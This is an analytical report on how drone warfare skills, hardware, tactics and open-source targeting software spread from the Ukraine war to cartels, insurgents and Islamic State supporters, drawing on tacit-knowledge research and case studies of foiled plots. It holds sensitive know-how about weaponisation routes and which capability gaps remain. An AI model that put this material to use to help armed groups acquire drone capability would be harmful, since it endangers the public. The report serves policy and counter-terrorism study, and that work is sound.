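# How hobbyist and messaging-app networks spread military drone and AI capability to armed groups

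## What kind of military capability is spreading, and to whom?

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, fast aircraft flown through a live video feed, which the pilot usually watches in goggles. Hobbyists developed it for racing. IDSA's *First Person View (FPV) Drones* dates the first amateur race to 2011, in Karlsruhe, Germany, and The Economist reports that the fastest racing drones now reach almost 250 kilometres per hour. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers began using FPV drones as one-way weapons, flying them into targets. Price was a large part of the attraction. The Economist's *How racing drones are used as improvised missiles in Ukraine* put one improvised model at $700, against around $75,000 for a Switchblade, a similar American weapon. Russian forces built their own versions, and Russia's defence ministry arranged a meeting with the national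 drone racing federation. *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that FPV drones accounted for 60–80 per cent of front-line strikes by October 2025. That same month, three explosive drones went off outside a prosecutor's office in Tijuana, Mexico. Mexican officials confirmed that a cartel had sent them, and the drone news site DroneXL (2025) saw FPV tactics from the Ukrainian front in the attack.

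Non-state armed groups are organised groups that use force and are not part of a state's forces. The term covers cartels, insurgents, militias and terrorist organisations, whose resources for obtaining and building drones vary widely. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, describes the Lebanese group Hezbollah flying Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004. It also describes the Chin National Army in Myanmar, which has a dedicated unit that modifies shop-bought drones, and the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which set up its own production facilities. The main groups in Mexico are the Cártel Jalisco Nueva Generación and the Sinaloa Cartel, both of which the United States designated as terrorist organisations in 2025 (GNET, *From Kyiv to Culiacán*, 2026). Lone plotters, whom much of the Lowy brief covers, fall outside the definition,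 but their cases help to show how much one person can learn alone.

### Hardware, skill, tactics and software

"Drone capability" runs together four things that a group can acquire separately: hardware, the skill to fly and repair it, tactics, and software.

Hardware is the easiest capability to get. Paterson and Khalil put the Chinese manufacturer DJI's share of the global consumer drone market at around 70 per cent, and anyone can buy its products in an ordinary shop. Ginn and Goodwin add that online marketplaces sell components as commodities, which makes it easier for newcomers to start. Newer designs are spreading too. A fibre-optic drone receives commands through a thin cable that it unspools in flight, so radio jamming does not affect it. Russia was the first to deploy this type, and Ginn and Goodwin report that it had reached Mexican criminals by October 2025.

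Ginn and Goodwin asked serving Ukrainian drone operators to think through several criminal scenarios, and concluded that human expertise is central to drone capability. They say pilots matter most, but that a group also needs engineers, workshop workers and people who can modify firmware, the software built into a device, to fly more than a few drones.

Tactics are the knowledge of what to do with a working drone. The Ukrainian operators stressed organisation. In a scenario about an attack on a protected person, most of the team would do surveillance and only a minority would fly. In another, about smuggling grenades across a border, they judged the flight entirely feasible but the profit too small to justify it. A group can therefore have good drones and pilots but no worthwhile use for them. Tactics are also the easiest of the four to learn by watching, because the Russian and Ukrainian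 armies publish so much footage. For this reason, *Ten Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), calls the war's tactics and strategies "open source".

Software ranges from programs that keep a drone level to targeting software, which helps find, recognise, follow or hit a target. Some of it is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code under a public licence. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. Unlike a skill, which each person has to learn, software can be copied without loss.

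### What a manual can and cannot teach

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and follow, such as a manual or code. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down, and people usually gain it by practice or from someone experienced. Learning to fly a drone takes both. A beginner can read in an evening what each control stick does, but on a first flight in goggles will still turn too late, misjudge the gap between two trees and hit the ground, because written instructions can't convey how distance looks through a small camera or how hard to push against a gust. Pilots learn this after enough crashes, but would struggle to explain how they do it.

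The literature disagrees on how much of this practice an armed group needs. Gamba (2025) argues in *Above the Battlefield* that low-cost drones need little or no formal training and that online tutorials can teach the basics. Ginn and Goodwin's operators, however, consider skilled people central. Ukraine's army also needed training, despite the wartime pressure to move quickly. More than two years into the invasion, GZERO Media's *How Ukrainians learn to pilot kamikaze drones that destroy tanks* reported an urgent need for it.

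Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating different kinds of drone as one. Gamba describes the DJI Mavic 3 as an FPV model, but it is a camera drone that hovers when the pilot lets go of the controls, and a novice can learn to fly it within a day. A racing-type FPV drone gives its pilot far less help. Gamba's claim seems about right for camera drones, but the operators' testimony is better evidence for FPV drones, even if pilots are not neutral judges of how much their skill matters.

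### The online channels and their rivals

Three online channels could carry drone knowledge to armed groups.

Hobby forums and hobbyists' tutorial videos are the oldest of these networks. *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization* (Costa, 2026), written for a United Nations crime research institute, counts more than 80,000 members in the largest enthusiasts' community. Costa ties the community's habits to "maker culture", in which people learn informally from their peers. Many of these communities promote responsible use, but Costa also finds weapon-related tutorials on mainstream video platforms, though one might expect them only on the dark web. This shows that the material exists and has an audience, but Costa does not trace any armed group's programme back to it.

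Messaging apps, especially Telegram, carry footage and files quickly through public channels or private chats. Gamba writes that many armed groups take part in Telegram and dark-web forums, where they follow battlefield techniques and can find design files and tutorials.

The remaining online channel is the code repository, a website where programmers store and share software. Gamba notes that both armies in Ukraine rely increasingly on open-source code, and judges that armed groups could modify open-source control systems for themselves. Small Wars Journal lists digital repositories among the ways knowledge reaches cartels, along with individuals and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The last category would include a chatbot that answers technical questions. Its help is measured as uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system compared with without it.

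Capability also spreads by four routes that need no forum or channel. Fighters can travel to a war, train there and take the skill home. A group can hire veterans who already have the skill; an interviewee named Krame told Small Wars Journal (2026) that many former Mexican soldiers had been in Ukraine, and described a growing flow of expertise from that war to the cartels. A state can sponsor a group. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* says that most drones come by direct transfer, with technical assistance and training from the sponsor, and that Hezbollah passes its own expertise on to other Iran-aligned groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. Finally, a group can buy from ordinary shops, which supply hardware and very little else.

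Forums and repositories work well for knowledge that can be written down. Video can show a tactic or a repair, but it cannot correct the viewer's mistakes. Instructors and returning fighters pass on the skills that are hard to put into words. A state sponsor can supply hardware, skill, tactics and software together. Most groups without a sponsor presumably mix these routes, buying the drone in a shop, copying the tactic from a video and paying someone who can fly. Groups also learn from one another. Experts told Gressier and Peña, in *Mexican Cartels Export Ukraine’s Drone Warfare to Guatemala*, that Ukrainian tactics had reached Guatemala through Mexican cartels. If so, the Guatemalan groups could have learned those tactics without ever looking at a Ukrainian channel.

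### What counts as an AI drone

People use the term "AI drone" for machines that differ greatly in what they can do unaided, so it helps to place their functions on a scale.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still does | AI drone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight stabilisation | Keeps the aircraft steady | Steers, finds the target, hits it | No |
| Route following | Flies a course set in advance | Chooses the course and the destination | No |
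| Target recognition | Marks possible targets in the video | Chooses among them and steers | Yes |
| Terminal homing | Steers through the last part of the flight | Chooses the target | Yes |
| Target selection without a person | Finds a target, chooses it and strikes | Decides to launch, and where | Yes |

An AI drone is one whose software at least recognises or follows a target, but it need not be autonomous. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves "autonomous" for systems that can decide how to achieve a goal rather than execute steps a human programmed. It found that AI in Ukraine was improving single functions but typically not performing the whole process. A Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls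 this "task-level autonomy".

Terminal homing is the most commonly mentioned function, and it is fairly modest. The pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it if jamming cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to the focus tracking in a decent digital camera. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that it covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres. It also cites a count by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, who found that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine put on contract in 2024, about 0.5 per cent, definitely used AI guidance. That count is now old. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, and *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports AI-powered drones on both sides.

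Homing software, however modest, matters a good deal for the spread of capability because it can be copied and it takes over the part of the flight where tacit skill counts most. Without it, as Breaking Defense points out, a pilot who is exhausted, frightened or badly trained will often miss. Paterson and Khalil note that AI lowers the skill an operator needs, but that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. A group that can obtain someone else's finished product avoids much of the need for this expertise, but writing its own software is harder than learning to fly. Even a finished system may need attention, since Institute for the Study of War (2025) analysts found that drones with machine learning still generally depended on an operator to identify targets or to retrain the model for unfamiliar conditions.

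When sources seem to contradict each other about the most autonomous drones, they are often using different thresholds. A commentary in War on the Rocks counts a system as truly autonomous only if it carries out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data. *Defining Autonomy* uses a similarly demanding standard and says that nobody has fielded such a system, though Russia has come closest. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These statements are compatible because a drone may choose its own target and still depend on people for much of the mission. Kryzhanivska also reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, but such guidance does not by itself mean that the drones chose their targets.

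Claims about armed groups need the same care. Gamba writes that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Islamic State now deploy AI-assisted drones, but doesn't specify what the AI does. The term could describe simple tracking software or a weapon that selects its own targets.

### Documented, officially alleged, inferred

Claims about armed groups fall into three grades. A claim is documented when outsiders can inspect the evidence, such as wreckage, a seized drone, a court file or footage that analysts have verified, or when the authorities have confirmed an event that took place in public. It is officially alleged when a government, police force or intelligence service asserts it without publishing proof. It is inferred when an analyst bases it on similarity, timing or plausibility.

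We grade each claim separately because one incident can involve several. In Tijuana, the explosions wrecked six vehicles and Mexican officials confirmed that a cartel was responsible, so we grade the attack as documented. The claim that the attackers took their method from Ukraine is an inference from the similarity between the methods.

The best-known allegation is that cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion, its force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. Small Wars Journal's *How Cartels are Adopting Drone Tactics from Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian counterintelligence investigated men who had entered under false identities and humanitarian cover. The story remains an official allegation, which the Atlantic Council qualifies with the words "if confirmed". Repetition makes it look better supported than it is, because the sources are not independent. GNET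 cites "growing evidence", but its link leads to the *Small Wars Journal* article, which summarises two news articles.

BISI's statement that insurgent groups "likely" share drone instructions over Telegram and similar apps is an inference. It is plausible and appropriately hedged, but no named group or recovered message supports it. Such evidence is scarce partly because watching a tutorial leaves almost nothing for an outsider to find, whereas enlisting in a foreign army creates border records and enlistment papers. Thin evidence is therefore a weaker reason to think online channels are unimportant than it would be for travelling fighters.

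Dates are also uncertain, which makes it hard to estimate diffusion lag, the time between the originator's first documented use of a technique and a given later group's. Ginn and Goodwin write that the Islamic State armed drones in 2016 and Mexican cartels followed in 2017. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* says only that the cartels have operated weaponised drones "since at least 2020". The lag is about a year by Ginn and Goodwin's dates, but could be as long as four years if the cartels started in 2020.

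## How much can armed groups learn from manuals, forums and Telegram channels?

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He meant this to apply to scientists as much as to cyclists. If he was right, every manual leaves something out, and its usefulness depends on how badly the reader needs the missing part for the task at hand. Researchers have studied this for lasers, nuclear weapons and homemade bombs. Research on armed drones is newer and relies mostly on what extremists post, so the older studies are still the best guide to what a person can learn from reading.

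### Lasers and atomic bombs

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a small and fairly cheap gas laser. Anyone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later staff at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. None of the people interviewed had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The successful laboratories had visited a working laser, telephoned the people who ran it or hired someone who had worked there. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back. One British group made what its members believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

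Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for a rival to repeat it. But often the builders did not know what needed writing down. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold a heavy component close to the electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the component on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work, even though the diagram was accurate. Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves in the equations it had received, while an American laboratory successfully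 used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

More detailed written instructions did not remove the problem. Collins describes an American laboratory that set out to follow a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Its staff began by phoning the authors. Decades later, Collins (2001) found a similar problem with measurements of sapphire. Western laboratories took 20 years to repeat the measurements Russian scientists had made, partly because the Western laboratories lacked the necessary tacit knowledge.

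Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because states wanted them badly and spent heavily on them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support and some of the best physicists in Europe, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that part of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a ruined country. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Decades later, designers at the two main American weapons laboratories insisted in interviews that their work still needed human judgement,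 even with computer programs of up to a million lines.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a well-known experiment on the other side of the argument. The Livermore laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified material. They produced a design but never had to build it, and building was the stage that delayed the Soviet and British programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi also allow that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly. A group that will accept something crude, as most armed groups presumably will, needs less tacit knowledge than one that wants to match the best.

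Physicists who could not build a TEA laser could eventually buy one. Canadian firms had begun selling them by the time Collins was writing, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Drone users have been able to buy ready-made drones for years. *Moving Targets* (Hambling, 2025) describes an early $629 DJI model whose autopilot did most of the flying. The laser and bomb studies therefore apply best to people who build their own FPV drones or try to turn a drone into a weapon, and are a poor guide to a group that buys a camera drone to watch an army post.

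### Training terrorists online

Kenney (2010) argued in *Beyond the Internet* that the same gap limits terrorists who train online, because the internet is good at spreading explicit knowledge but not much use for spreading tacit knowledge.

The argument draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, during which Kenney interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officers. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney describes this work and notes that the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were far better educated than the men who bombed London's transport system in 2005, but could not make a working bomb. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan.

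Kenney also found that practical skills are hard to apply in a different setting. Al-Qaeda first chose two veteran fighters as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001. They struggled to rent a flat in southern California, let alone learn English and finish flight training, and al-Qaeda had to replace them. Experience on the Ukrainian front may likewise be less useful in a European city than it sounds.

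Practice is also risky. Bomb-makers improve by making bombs, which neighbours and police notice. Some militants reduced the risk by letting trainees fire a weapon or set off a charge only on the last day of a course, so trainees hardly practised.

This constraint is probably weaker for drones. Hobbyists fly them legally, and a person who crashes one in a field looks like any other beginner. *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson and Chambers, 2026) reports a forum discussion from October 2024 in which supporters of Islamic State (IS) said that learning drone skills was safer than learning to make explosives. However, this applies only to flying and ordinary building. Anyone who wants to arm the drone still needs explosives, and therefore still faces the problem Kenney describes.

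Anne Stenersen, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied the online training material itself and reached a similar view. *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (Stenersen, 2008) concluded that jihadi websites were a "resource bank" that sympathisers kept up for one another, and that al-Qaeda had made few organised efforts to train anyone through them. Conway, Parker and Looney, reviewing the sceptics, quote her description of the internet as a "pre-school of jihad" and note that much of the bomb-making advice online was wrong. The advice was also slow to appear. *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’* (Stenersen, 2013) found that jihadi groups had developed one kind of roadside bomb in Iraq more than five years before an instruction video appeared on a jihadi forum.

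Some people did teach themselves, though. Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed the government quarter in Oslo in 2011, claimed he spent 200 hours finding and studying instructions and then two months making the explosives. Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, experimented on an abandoned farm. Dhiren Barot, a British member of al-Qaeda, spent months on research and relied mainly on libraries and ordinary publications. Stenersen reads these cases as evidence that a patient and capable person can manage without jihadi forums. The forums matter more for people who lack patience or ability, and whose main difficulty is knowing where to begin.

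### What a teacher adds to a text

On 20 April 2011 a member of a jihadi forum opened a thread offering a beginners' course on explosives, which Stenersen followed as it ran. The organiser posted lessons, set homework and answered questions in the thread and by private message. The first part ended with an exam. The thread eventually drew more than 19,000 views, the most in that section of the forum. But only 58 members posted in it during the course, nine of them more than ten times, and six handed in the exam. Stenersen estimates that at most ten or twenty people took an active part.

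The teaching lasted a month. The supposed expert behind the lessons lost internet access for unexplained reasons, and the organiser carried on alone. The organiser disappeared after the tenth lesson, and the course stopped. Stenersen sees reliance on one or two people as the main weakness of such courses.

While it lasted, the thread offered things that a downloaded manual could not. The lessons came in order, and learners could ask questions and read the answers to everyone else's. The organiser added pictures and video clips to the written lessons, a combination that Stenersen had seldom seen on jihadi forums in 2008. The expert's reputation also helped, because beginners cannot tell sound instructions from dangerous ones and so rely heavily on the name attached. Someone had been posting as the course's expert since at least 2006 and had written manuals that circulated widely. Members addressed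 the expert as "Professor", and a forum administrator pinned the thread. This gave people a reason to choose this material over the rest, though it does not prove that the expert was competent.

Asking questions online is of limited use to beginners because they don't know which details matter. Collins noticed that laboratories could politely answer whatever a visitor asked and still protect their secrets by volunteering nothing, because visitors had the same problem. Even when an online teacher is eager to help, a beginner won't ask whether an electrical lead is too long unless they already suspect that its length matters. An instructor in the room would see the problem at once. Video helps because it records details that the person filming never thought to mention, but the learner still has to notice them.

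Stenersen also describes three men in Ohio who wanted to prepare to fight in Iraq. In 2004 and 2005 they collected jihadi instruction videos, and one of them knew a forum that offered basic and advanced courses. They still looked for a human trainer, and the former special forces soldier they found was working undercover for the FBI. Stenersen takes their search as a sign that they could not absorb the material on their own, and adds that they were poor judges of it, since one man wanted to train recruits with a video far too advanced for beginners.

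### The drone lessons of Islamic State supporters

IS used to teach in camps and workshops. After it lost its territory in Iraq and Syria, supporters moved the teaching online, and over the past few years it has increasingly covered drones. *The Islamic State's Emerging Drone Instruction Ecosystem* (Sangwan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this online teaching. Many contributors are hobbyists or technically minded supporters who hold no position in the organisation but enjoy solving problems and want to stay useful to the movement.

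Armed groups have largely stopped writing comprehensive manuals and now usually publish short lessons on one topic. Sangwan attributes the change mainly to security, since a short technical file attracts less attention than a complete manual, and to the needs of readers scattered across dozens of countries with different equipment. Short lessons probably also teach better, because a learner can finish one step and ask about it before starting the next. Some channels on encrypted messaging services have come to resemble the maker communities that Costa described, where people post problems and others post fixes.

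The best-known product of this network is a drone series that one supporter, who already had a following for material on explosives, began to publish in April 2024. By January 2026 the series had six issues in Arabic and English, which covered the different kinds of drone, then how to build one, and finally how to arm it. Peterson and Chambers report a seventh issue in April 2026, as well as a second publisher that has released three drone guides in Arabic since December 2025. They also found a Facebook profile belonging to the first publisher's main contact, which suggested that this person had been in Syria when IS was setting up its caliphate. This is an inference from a profile that has since disappeared, but if it is right, at least one of the people teaching others may have learned in a war.

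The two studies differ on how much a reader can learn from this material. Sangwan thinks the series could take someone with a limited technical background from basic familiarity to building a working drone that can carry a payload. Peterson and Chambers agree that the guides lower the barrier to entry but find that the knowledge in them "is not sufficient alone to prepare the reader to conduct operations". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sangwan is describing how to assemble a drone, and Peterson and Chambers how to use one in an attack. Neither study tested the lessons on beginners. Both rely on experts' reading of the material, and Collins's physicists would probably have called many articles complete before they tried to build from them.

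Peterson and Chambers point out that both sets of guides cover the stages before an attack but leave out how to operate a drone against an enemy. That knowledge circulates mostly in news channels with ties to the IS branches in West Africa and the Sahel, whose fighters use drones in combat. A supporter in Europe can follow both the guides and the channels, but the channels don't offer structured training, and nobody there will watch the supporter fly and explain what went wrong. Some members of one forum hoped that AI systems might help with the technical side.

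### What takedowns changed

The drone series was easy to find when it first appeared. Supporters posted links to ordinary file-sharing sites and uploaded the files again whenever a site removed them. According to Sangwan, this ended in October 2024. Since then, readers have had to contact the publisher to get the files privately, and only the covers still circulate widely.

Peterson and Chambers dispute that the retreat was so complete. They found links to public file-sharing sites on one forum in November 2024 and on another platform as late as June 2025. They do not make clear whether the publisher or an admirer posted them. If it was an admirer, Sangwan may be right about the publisher's decision and wrong only about its result, because old copies kept surfacing. Sangwan's stronger claim, that personal contact had become the only way to get the manuals, was not true in June 2025. The second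 publisher never retreated to the same extent and still uploads guides directly to its own channels.

The reasons for the change are also uncertain. Peterson and Chambers say that the first publisher spread its private contacts over more messaging services after the arrest of Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, which they date to October 2024. French police arrested Durov on 24 August 2024, so the publisher's retreat came some weeks after the arrest, not in the same month as the paper's date suggests. The arrest may still have contributed, as may the steady removal of links, but neither study has evidence from inside the network that would settle the question.

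Takedowns clearly made public links short-lived. Peterson and Chambers describe a forum where somebody reported every link and the file-sharing site removed it within hours or even minutes. The effect on learning is much harder to establish, because nobody has counted the readers before and after. If the 2011 explosives course is a guide, with a few dozen participants for many thousands of views, fast removal mostly gets rid of casual viewers, and the committed few will write to the publisher. But Stenersen worried about less dedicated people who needed somewhere easy to start, and they are the most likely to give up when the link is dead. They may also hesitate to contact a stranger who could be a police officer, as happened in the Ohio case.

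Sangwan describes small private groups whose members help one another solve technical problems. A learner in such a group may receive better teaching than someone who only downloaded a file, because the teacher can answer questions and correct mistakes. Takedowns that push people into these groups could therefore leave the network with fewer learners who each learn more. This is a guess, and it will be difficult to check because the groups are hidden from researchers as well as moderators.

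Peterson and Chambers conclude that the pressure has not "severely inhibited" the flow of knowledge, and cite the growing number of attack plans that involve drones. That increase would be good evidence if the plotters had learned from the network, but the cases give little reason to think that most of them did.

### Who the plotters were and how far they got

Most of the plots outside war zones involve individuals or very small cells. The table lists six that Peterson and Chambers or Paterson and Khalil describe in some detail. All six ended in arrests before an attack.

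| Plot | Who was behind it | How far the drone part got |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2017 | A long-time IS supporter | Had several drones, drone kits and explosive material |
| Britain, 2023 | A PhD student supporting IS | Built a fixed-wing drone with 3D-printed parts |
| Phoenix, 2024 | A minor, inspired by IS | Planned to attack a fleeing crowd with a drone |
| Nashville, 2024 | One man targeting a power station | Planned to use a homemade drone with explosives |
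| Belgium, October 2025 | Jihadist suspects targeting the prime minister | Planned a drone bomb; one suspect had a 3D printer at home |
| Queensland, November 2025 | Seven people; motive not given | Had a drone with an explosive device mounted on it |

The Phoenix plotter was sentenced in May 2026, so that case is documented. For several of the others, the public record is mainly what police and prosecutors have alleged.

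Some of these people could not have learned from the drone series, because they were arrested before its first issue came out in April 2024. They were the Michigan supporter, the British student, and the people behind plots in Hawaii in 2017 and in Germany and Barcelona in 2020, which Peterson and Chambers also list. The second publisher's first drone guide appeared in December 2025, after every arrest in the table. The Phoenix, Nashville, Belgian and Queensland plotters could have read the earlier series, but neither Peterson and Chambers nor Paterson and Khalil report that any of them did.

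The only IS supporter in the table known to have built a drone for an attack was a doctoral student. This fits Stenersen's view that able and patient people can teach themselves. It fits less well with the trend Peterson and Chambers see toward younger plotters without military training or higher education. They base the trend on roughly ten cases over nine years, and at least one date looks wrong. They date a Michigan plot involving someone with a military background to 2019, but their description closely resembles the case of a former National Guard member whom US authorities arrested there in May 2025. If this is the same case, one of the most recent plotters had military training, which leaves little evidence for the trend.

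Police stopped these plotters before they could fail on their own, but a lack of skill may have contributed to the arrests. People who cannot manage alone look for help, ask questions, buy the wrong things and take longer, all of which gives investigators more to find. Kenney makes the same argument about bomb-makers. The record also leaves out plotters who follow a guide, can't get the drone to fly and lose interest, so the true rate of failure is probably higher than the cases suggest.

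Lone attackers have had more success using drones for reconnaissance than as weapons. Paterson and Khalil note that the gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had surveyed his targets with a drone, and that one of the men who tried to kill Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign used one to scout. They also list some attackers outside conflict zones who did get armed drones into the air. In 2018, attackers used two drones with explosives in a failed attempt to kill Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. In 2021, attackers sent drones with explosives against the home of Mustafa Al-Kadhimi, then Iraq's prime minister, who also survived. Paterson and Khalil link the Venezuelan attack to military defectors and attribute the Iraqi one to insurgents. Both groups presumably had training and colleagues that a teenager in Arizona did not.

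A small jihadist group in Russia's North Caucasus is an apparent exception. In September 2025 it announced in its magazine that it had an armed quadcopter, and a week later that it had three more. Peterson and Chambers call this one of the few examples of sustained drone use by a cell outside the IS provinces. The evidence is the group's own announcements and pictures, which show that it has drones but not how well its members fly them. It is not known where they learned to use them.

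### Hobby forums and the war's own channels

The discussion so far covers only channels that extremists run for one another. It is plausible that armed groups also learn in ordinary hobby forums, or in the channels where Ukrainian and Russian volunteers trade advice, but there is very little direct evidence of this.

In 2003, an Israeli newspaper reported that members of Hamas had been discussing model aircraft bombs on online forums for months. This report, cited in *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025), is one of the few that comes close to showing an armed group learning from forums. *On the Horizon* does not say what kind of forums they were, so these may have been Hamas's own supporters talking among themselves. It describes Hamas's drone work in those years as rudimentary and attributes its later progress largely to Iranian support, with captured or crashed Israeli drones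 as another likely source.

Recent studies treat hobby forums mostly as places to monitor. Sangwan advises moderators to look out for questions that follow the steps of a drone build too neatly, and Peterson and Chambers want the authorities to have better relations with hobbyists, who might spot a terrorist looking for help. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither comes with an example of a terrorist who looked for help there. Such a person would be hard to pick out anyway, because a would-be attacker has the same questions about motors and radios as everybody else.

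The evidence on Ukrainian and Russian channels is similar. IS supporters want to learn from the war. In the forum discussion of October 2024 they repeatedly urged one another to study how Ukraine uses drones, and one of the newer Arabic guides refers to Ukraine in its title. But this does not show that anyone joined a Ukrainian or Russian channel or learned something there that worked. The reading material that one supporter shared after the discussion consisted of textbooks on aerodynamics, drone design and programming.

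In *From the Middle East to the Sahel*, a report for Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, Muresan (2026) writes that knowledge reaches the African affiliates of IS and al-Qaeda primarily through digital channels. The claim concerns encrypted channels that the two networks control themselves. It comes from a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, by way of a magazine article, and Muresan offers no recovered messages or files in support, so it is best treated as an analyst's inference. Muresan also writes that a few experienced IS fighters went from Syria and Iraq to the Sahel, and that they brought something digital networks could not replace.

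Organised groups have usually had other ways to learn. When IS built up its drone force in the 2010s, according to Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, it put a central committee in charge, standardised its munitions and bought parts through front companies. It also held enough territory to experiment with little interference. Its fighters could practise, fail in front of colleagues and try again the next day. Supporters abroad find this part of learning the hardest to arrange, and some of them seem to know it. In April 2026, members of an IS forum discussing how best to acquire drone skills named Ukraine as the war they could learn most from, but agreed that for anyone prepared to emigrate to IS-held land, it was simplest to learn in the Sahel or West Africa.

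## How much military capability does open-source drone software carry?

Flight software holds a drone steady in a gust by reading the motion sensors many times a second and correcting the motors before a pilot would notice the wobble. The user gets the result of somebody else's skill without having to learn it, whereas a manual can only explain the technique. Some of Collins's physicists got much the same thing by buying a finished laser, but they had to pay for it, while open-source flight software is free to copy.

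Someone still has to load the software onto a suitable aircraft, configure it correctly for that aircraft and work out what is wrong when the drone drifts or flips over. Part of the tacit knowledge therefore moves from the pilot to the technician, which helps explain why the Ukrainian operators Ginn and Goodwin describe wanted people who could modify firmware as well as people who could fly.

### Which software is free

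A drone that can recognise a target needs several layers of software, and some are much easier to get than others.

| Layer | What it does | Can anyone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Keeps the aircraft stable and carries out steering commands | Yes, free |
| Mission planning | Lets a person plot a route on a map and send it to the drone | Yes, free |
| General image-recognition tools | Find everyday objects in pictures and can learn new ones | Yes, free |
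| Models trained on military targets | Recognise particular vehicles, aircraft or positions | Harder, because training needs realistic images |
| Integration | Makes the other layers work together on one aircraft | Mostly custom work |

Flight-control and mission-planning software has been free for years. Dronecode, an American non-profit under the Linux Foundation, looks after flight-control software, a protocol for messages between drones and ground stations, and a control program for phones and computers. In *Community Update*, Roche, who manages Dronecode, counts more than 15,000 contributors and over a million drones that use its standards. The other big project is ArduPilot, whose software can run helicopters, aeroplanes, ground vehicles and submarines. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that it is installed on more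 than a million vehicles. Both vehicle totals are round numbers from the projects themselves.

Anyone who installs ArduPilot also benefits from extensive testing. ArduPilot's guidelines for AI-assisted contributions require every change to pass simulated flights and a long list of automatic checks before the volunteer maintainers accept it. But this testing covers ordinary flying, so a group that alters the code for combat has to test the alterations itself, and its mistakes can injure its own people. *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, an article by a Swedish master sergeant published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes a Russian modification meant to keep drones in the air after they lost contact with the pilot. The modification also left pilots unable to switch off the motors, and some people were injured.

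The default settings of open-source drone software suit hobbyists better than soldiers. *Reverse Engineering* notes that the standard messaging protocol has no encryption or authentication by default, so an opponent may be able to send a drone false commands or mislead its operator. A combat unit can't ignore this risk the way a farmer surveying a field usually can.

### What remains scarce

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* describes the AI in small attack drones as often just a basic algorithm trained on a very specific set of data. Free tools are good at finding cars in clear photographs. To find a camouflaged vehicle from a shaking camera at dusk, a model must be trained on similar images, and few people outside an army have enough of them. An army's model may not help much elsewhere, because its training data shows that army's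 enemies and the weather where it fights.

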